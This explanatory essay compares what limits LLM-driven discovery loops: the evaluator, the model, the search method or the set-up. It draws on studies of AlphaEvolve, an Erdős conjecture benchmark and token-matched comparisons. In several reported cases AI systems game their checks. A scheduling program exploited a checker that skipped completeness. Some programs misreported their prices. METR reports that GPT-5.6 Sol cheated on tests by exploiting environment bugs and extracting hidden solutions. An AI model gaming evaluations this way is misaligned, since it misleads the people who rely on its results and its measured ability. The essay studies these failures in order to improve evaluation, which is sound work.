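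| The proxy rises while the independent score stalls or falls | The evaluator | The search for brighter proteins with a frozen surrogate |
| Both scores flatten | Usually the generator, the search method or the problem set-up | The Fourier inequality on which every method stopped at 0.3521 until researchers restated the problem |

Both scores can also plateau because there is nothing better to find. FrontierMath: Open Problems is a collection of unsolved problems whose answers a program can check. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) reports that the collection's developers estimate that 10–40% of the problems have no answer of the required kind. The score may also fail to guide the search, as in the bijection study, where many different programs got the same score. This is a weakness of the evaluator even if it never accepts a wrong answer.

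The proxy score can also flatten because an exploit has reached a score that no valid candidate can match. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion*, ran three evolutionary systems 40 times each on several tasks, with 200 iterations per run. One task was to order database transactions so that they finish as early as possible. The evaluator checked that no transaction appeared twice, but it didn't check that all of them appeared. One of the systems, AdaEvolve, averaged 4,766 across its 40 runs, and its best run scored 21,277. The program from that run scheduled only one transaction from each workload of 100.

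In a second paper, *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, the same group (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) audited the results by rerunning the programs and crediting each run only with its best complete schedule. Counted this way, the top score was about 4,400. The proxy score had risen more than fourfold as the number of runs grew, but the search had not found a better scheduler.

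Only two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs found the one-transaction exploit. A single run, which is all many papers do, would have had a 5% chance of finding it, and ten runs would have had a 44% chance. *Evolution or Illusion* also reports that AdaEvolve's score on this task stopped improving after 40 iterations, and concludes that further iterations were wasted. More likely, the score plateaued because the exploit had taken the lead by then.

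The two curves can indicate that the evaluator is the limit, but they can't separate the effects of the generator, the search method and the set-up. To do that, an experimenter has to change one of them and hold the rest fixed. The experiment with MLE-bench agents comes closest to a full comparison. Repairing the evaluation helped more than upgrading the model, but the researchers compared the two models only under the repaired evaluation, so nobody knows how much the better model would have gained under the faulty one.

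The result of such a swap also depends on the size of each change, so a major repair to the evaluator will look more important than a minor model upgrade. The odds formula for pass-or-fail checks multiplies the generator's term by the verifier's, so neither accounts for a fixed share of the result.

### Changing only the model

Georgiev and colleagues compared a cheap and an expensive model inside AlphaEvolve on an autocorrelation problem. The goal is to make the peak as low as possible when a non-negative function is combined with itself in a certain way, and any function with a low enough peak improves the known bound. They ran 50 experiments with the cheap model and 20 with the expensive one. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls, but its price was about 15 times lower per input token and 30 times lower per output token. If the calls were of similar length, its total cost was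 between 7.5 and 15 times lower. Beating the published bound cost a few dollars with the cheapest model.

On this problem, a better model made the search faster. But on the harder problem of finding small Nikodym sets, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. A Nikodym set is a set of points in a grid such that every point of the grid lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. Georgiev and colleagues don't say how long they let the cheap model run, so a much longer search might have succeeded, but the failure looks like a limit on what the model could find.

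Runs that used only top models sometimes did worse than runs that mixed in cheaper ones. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that the cheaper models' ideas were worse on average but more varied.

FunSearch gained nothing from larger models, but AlphaEvolve gains from better ones. FunSearch used short functions and sparse prompts, which may have left a stronger model little room to improve the results. This is a guess, because the two systems also differ in many other ways.

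*Autonomous Discovery of Wireless Communications Algorithms* (Aït Aoudia, Hoydis et al., 2026) reports a similar dependence on the model in research at Nvidia. Smaller models produced much less competitive algorithms on complex tasks and needed more iterations. Even when they proposed strong ideas, they often implemented them incorrectly or ignored the instructions. The paper gives no figures for this comparison, and the researchers say they have not measured how much results vary between runs.

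One of their tasks was to write a radio receiver that works without pilots, the known reference symbols that a normal receiver uses to measure how the channel distorts a signal. The search with GPT-5.5 ran for 42 generations, and the best error score stopped improving after 25. The researchers then tested the chosen receiver on two kinds of radio channel that the search had not used, and it carried as much data as a neural network trained for the same job. This is a single independent measurement rather than a curve, but it gives no sign that the search overfitted its simulator. The plateau could come from the model, the search method or the physics of the channel.

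### Sixty-eight open problems with a strict check

The clearest comparison of models under one evaluator comes from Epoch AI and the mathematician Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects the hundreds of problems posed by Paul Erdős. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026 and whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each model got one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time.

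GPT-6 Astra solved two problems. It disproved a conjecture about colouring infinite graphs and proved another about the prime factors of sums. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

The check leaves little room for exploits. The model works in one isolated container, and only the source text of its proof goes to another, where the proof checker Comparator examines it. Comparator accepts the proof only if it meets three conditions:

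- Its theorem, and every definition the theorem depends on, are identical to a trusted copy.
- It assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out the "sorry" placeholder.
- The whole proof passes Lean's kernel again from scratch.

A kernel bug could still let a false proof through, as one did in July, and a conjecture could be mistranslated. Google DeepMind's library of formal conjectures supplied 50 of the 68 statements. An AI system translated the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) says that errors may remain in the statements but that false positives from Lean itself should be "exceedingly rare".

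Astra solved both problems consistently, so luck is an unlikely explanation for the two solutions out of 68. Epoch AI also ran Astra outside the benchmark, and counting every attempt, it solved the graph problem six times out of six and the prime-factor problem four times out of four. All ten solutions cost less than $300. The other four models made eight attempts at these two problems and failed every time. The evaluator was the same and the budget was similar, so the model made the difference on these problems.

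More search helped Astra only a little. The benchmark run cost about $20,000 and solved two of the 68 conjectures, while all attempts together cost over $220,000 and solved five. Adamczewski and Bloom report another 172 completed but unsuccessful attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures. The runs varied in budget and set-up, so they don't show exactly how the number of solutions grows with spending.

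Some of the conjectures were within reach of other AI systems. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, many of them through OpenAI's October release, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). OpenAI used an unreleased model and may have spent much more on these problems, so the later successes could reflect a better model, a larger budget, or both.

A strict evaluator can also limit a model by rejecting correct work. A model that finds a valid argument but can't write it in Lean gets no credit. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, the unit distance conjecture, the written proof was 18 pages long. A later formalisation took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because the proof relied on a deep result that Lean's library didn't contain. Adamczewski and Bloom accept that their scores may substantially underestimate mathematical ability. The zeros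 for the other four models could therefore reflect weaker mathematics, weaker formalisation or both.

A single agent worked on each problem, revising its proof until the checker accepted it or the budget ran out, so this was not an evolutionary search either.

### Changing only the advice

The Nikodym problem also shows how much results can depend on the set-up. For one family of two-dimensional grids with *q* points to a side, mathematicians already knew how to leave out about *q*^(3/2) of the *q*² points. Without any hint, AlphaEvolve left out only on the order of *q* log *q*. Georgiev and colleagues then reran the experiment and told it that about *q*^(3/2) was possible. It immediately found constructions that left out a fixed fraction of *q*^(3/2) points and eventually matched the known size.

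For *q* = 10,201, ignoring constant factors, the version without the hint leaves out about 94,000 points, and the version with it leaves out about 1.03 million. The hint was one sentence in the prompt and did not include instructions for building the set. The results before it would have looked like a limit of the model, but adding the hint removed that limit.

Giving the system a method can help as much as giving it a target. On the autocorrelation problem, AlphaEvolve lowered the best known bound from 1.50992 to 1.5032 after the researchers told it about a numerical technique from earlier work. Georgiev and colleagues say AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert in the problem. They didn't measure this, and experts may also choose better scoring functions, so part of the benefit could come from the evaluator.

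Giving these hints requires knowing, or correctly guessing, that a better answer exists. On an open problem, a user can try several targets, but the search could end up pursuing one that is impossible to reach.

### Changing only the search

Plain sampling had already performed well compared with evolution in the study by Gideoni, Risi and Gal. In their token study, Oved and colleagues examine whether such comparisons are fair. An evolutionary prompt is longer than one that contains only the task, because it also includes the current program and some earlier ones. In their runs, an evolved candidate used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, while an independent sample used 4,000 to 6,000. Giving both methods the same number of candidates therefore gives evolution about six times the compute.

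Oved and colleagues compared the three evolutionary systems with independent sampling on five tasks, using the same model, gpt-5-mini, and the same token budget. After they removed exploits, evolution won 11 of the 15 comparisons by 5% or less and narrowly lost one. It won the other three by 23–28%, all on the Heilbronn problem. This problem asks for points in a triangle placed so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. They think evolution helps there because a good solution can be improved repeatedly.

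These margins are probably too low. Doubling the number of samples at the end of the comparison raised the sampling score by less than 1.4% on four tasks and by 3.6% on the fifth, while the evolutionary curves were still rising, so a longer comparison would favour evolution. Both methods used the same model and evaluator, so on those tasks the search method had begun to limit plain sampling.

The advantage also depends on the model, so an experiment with one model can't establish how much a search method helps. With gemini-2.5-flash on the three computer-systems tasks, evolution beat sampling by 30% on average. Oved and colleagues compare this with an average of 7% for gpt-5-mini, but that figure includes the two mathematical tasks. On the same three tasks, the average for gpt-5-mini is only about 2%.

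*Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel, 2026) also used a fixed token budget to compare 12 simple sequential loops, which show the model its earlier results, with repeated prompting that always starts from the same solution. Repeated prompting generally did better than the sequential loops at packing circles and worse at finding a short route through 100 cities. No loop was best on every task. The candidates in sequential loops became more alike as the search went on, but forcing the loops to keep more varied candidates didn't reliably improve the results.

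Runs that started better tended to end better. Spending part of the budget on independent attempts and starting the sequential search from the best one improved three established systems by 2–21% without increasing the total budget. Those systems had therefore been performing below what their model and evaluator allowed.

### When each test is expensive

All these comparisons assume that a loop can test as many candidates as it writes, which is often impossible in the laboratory. In *Scaling Science*, Ding (2026) argues that as models propose hypotheses faster, the bottleneck moves to evaluation, because good experiments are slow and expensive and the computer models that replace them make mistakes. BindCraft, a method for designing proteins, uses a structure predictor to generate and score its designs. When its developers screened candidates with another predictor, AlphaFold 3, a substantial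 share of the promising ones were false positives. Ding's paper proposes networks of automated laboratories and doesn't measure how often evaluation is the bottleneck.

Slow simulations can also limit a search. The wireless search spent most of its running time testing candidates. Each task took about four days on 16 GPUs, and the calls to the language model cost about $2,500. A more accurate simulation would leave time for fewer generations.

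Under these conditions, a better model can be worth more. Suppose a weaker model needs twice as many candidates, as on the autocorrelation problem. In the wireless search, the weaker model would save at most $2,500 in model costs but add several days on the GPUs. If every test were a four-day battery experiment on a single rig, a search that needs 50 tests with the stronger model would take 200 days, and the same search with the weaker model would take 400 days. The time and money spent on evaluation limit the loop, and the model determines how much the loop gets from each test. Approximate evaluators that choose which candidates to test, as in Janus, can also get more from the same number of tests.

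### One model, three measurements

The choice of evaluator can also change how capable a model appears. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, and the result depended on how METR scored those attempts. R&D World reports the three resulting figures.

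| Scoring of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400) |
| As successes | Over 270 hours |

The model and its attempts were the same in every row, but the highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. Counting cheating as failure may give too low a figure, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

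These tests used agents that work through one task at a time, not a search loop that generates thousands of candidates and keeps the top scorer, so the figures don't measure the effect of search pressure. They do show that a flawed evaluator can make it impossible to tell how good a model is, which people need to know before comparing two models.

### Do stronger models produce fewer false positives or more?

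METR detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model exploited bugs in the test environment and extracted hidden solutions. METR could read the model's unedited reasoning. If it lacked that access for earlier models, better detection could explain part of the increase. OpenAI's communications and legal staff reviewed and approved METR's post before publication.

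Two other results support this. In the circle-packing experiment with Vesper, the inspecting agent flagged programs only from the stronger of the two models. In Iyengar's HumanEval data, stronger models made fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes passed the tests. The table works out the earlier example of this effect for 1,000 candidates from each model.

| Per 1,000 candidates | Weak model | Strong model |
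|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100 | 870 |
| Wrong | 900 | 130 |
| Share of wrong candidates that pass | 1.5% | 31% |
| Wrong candidates that pass | 13.5 | 40.3 |
| Share of passing candidates that are wrong | 12% | 4% |

The strong model produces three times as many false positives, but a smaller share of its passing candidates are wrong. Which of these matters depends on how the loop chooses its winner. A loop that returns the first candidate to pass does better with the strong model, since a passing candidate is more likely to be correct. But if the loop keeps the highest-scoring candidate, a single exploit that outscores every genuine solution will be chosen even when most passing candidates are correct, and each extra exploit makes this more likely. The false positives on HumanEval were mostly ordinary mistakes, so they don't show how often strong models write such exploits.

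An evaluator that looks sound with one model can fail with another of similar ability. Oved and colleagues reran their scheduling task with gemini-2.5-flash and the same faulty evaluator. All 118 winning programs they checked scheduled every transaction, so none used the exploit that gave gpt-5-mini its top score. On another task, where programs plan data transfers between cloud providers, three of gemini's winning programs misreported their own price, as did two of gpt-5-mini's.

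### Three positions

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that an imperfect verifier limits what repeated sampling can achieve, however large the budget. The odds formula supports this as long as the generator and the verifier stay fixed. The limit is also lowest for weak models, which are the ones people most hope search can make up for. The argument matters little where the check is almost exact, as with Lean proofs. It also doesn't show how difficult a better verifier would be to build.

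One view is that the limit can be raised, because an evaluator flaw is a bug that someone can fix. The scheduling exploit and the KernelBench repairs both support this view. Counting the transactions in each schedule would have exposed the scheduling exploit. The view is weaker for open-ended tasks like those in Terminal Bench, where many exploits survived repeated repairs. People also have to notice a flaw before they can fix it.

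For GenProg and the KV-cache search, repairing the evaluator exposed a limit in the generator or the set-up. In the Erdős results and with the Nikodym hint, outcomes differed greatly even though the evaluator stayed the same. But researchers mostly run these loops on problems that already have a good evaluator, and the Erdős benchmark requires one, so the model and the set-up will look like the main limits. Problems without a usable evaluator rarely appear in the results, because nobody can run a loop on them.

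The disagreement is partly about what to hold fixed. Someone choosing a model for next week's run may have to accept the evaluator as it is, so the hard ceiling applies, but someone with months to work can repair the evaluator until the model or the set-up becomes the limit. To measure which change helps more, researchers would have to run a weaker and a stronger model with both the original and the repaired evaluator, at several budgets, and score all the winners independently. None of the studies above reports all four combinations.
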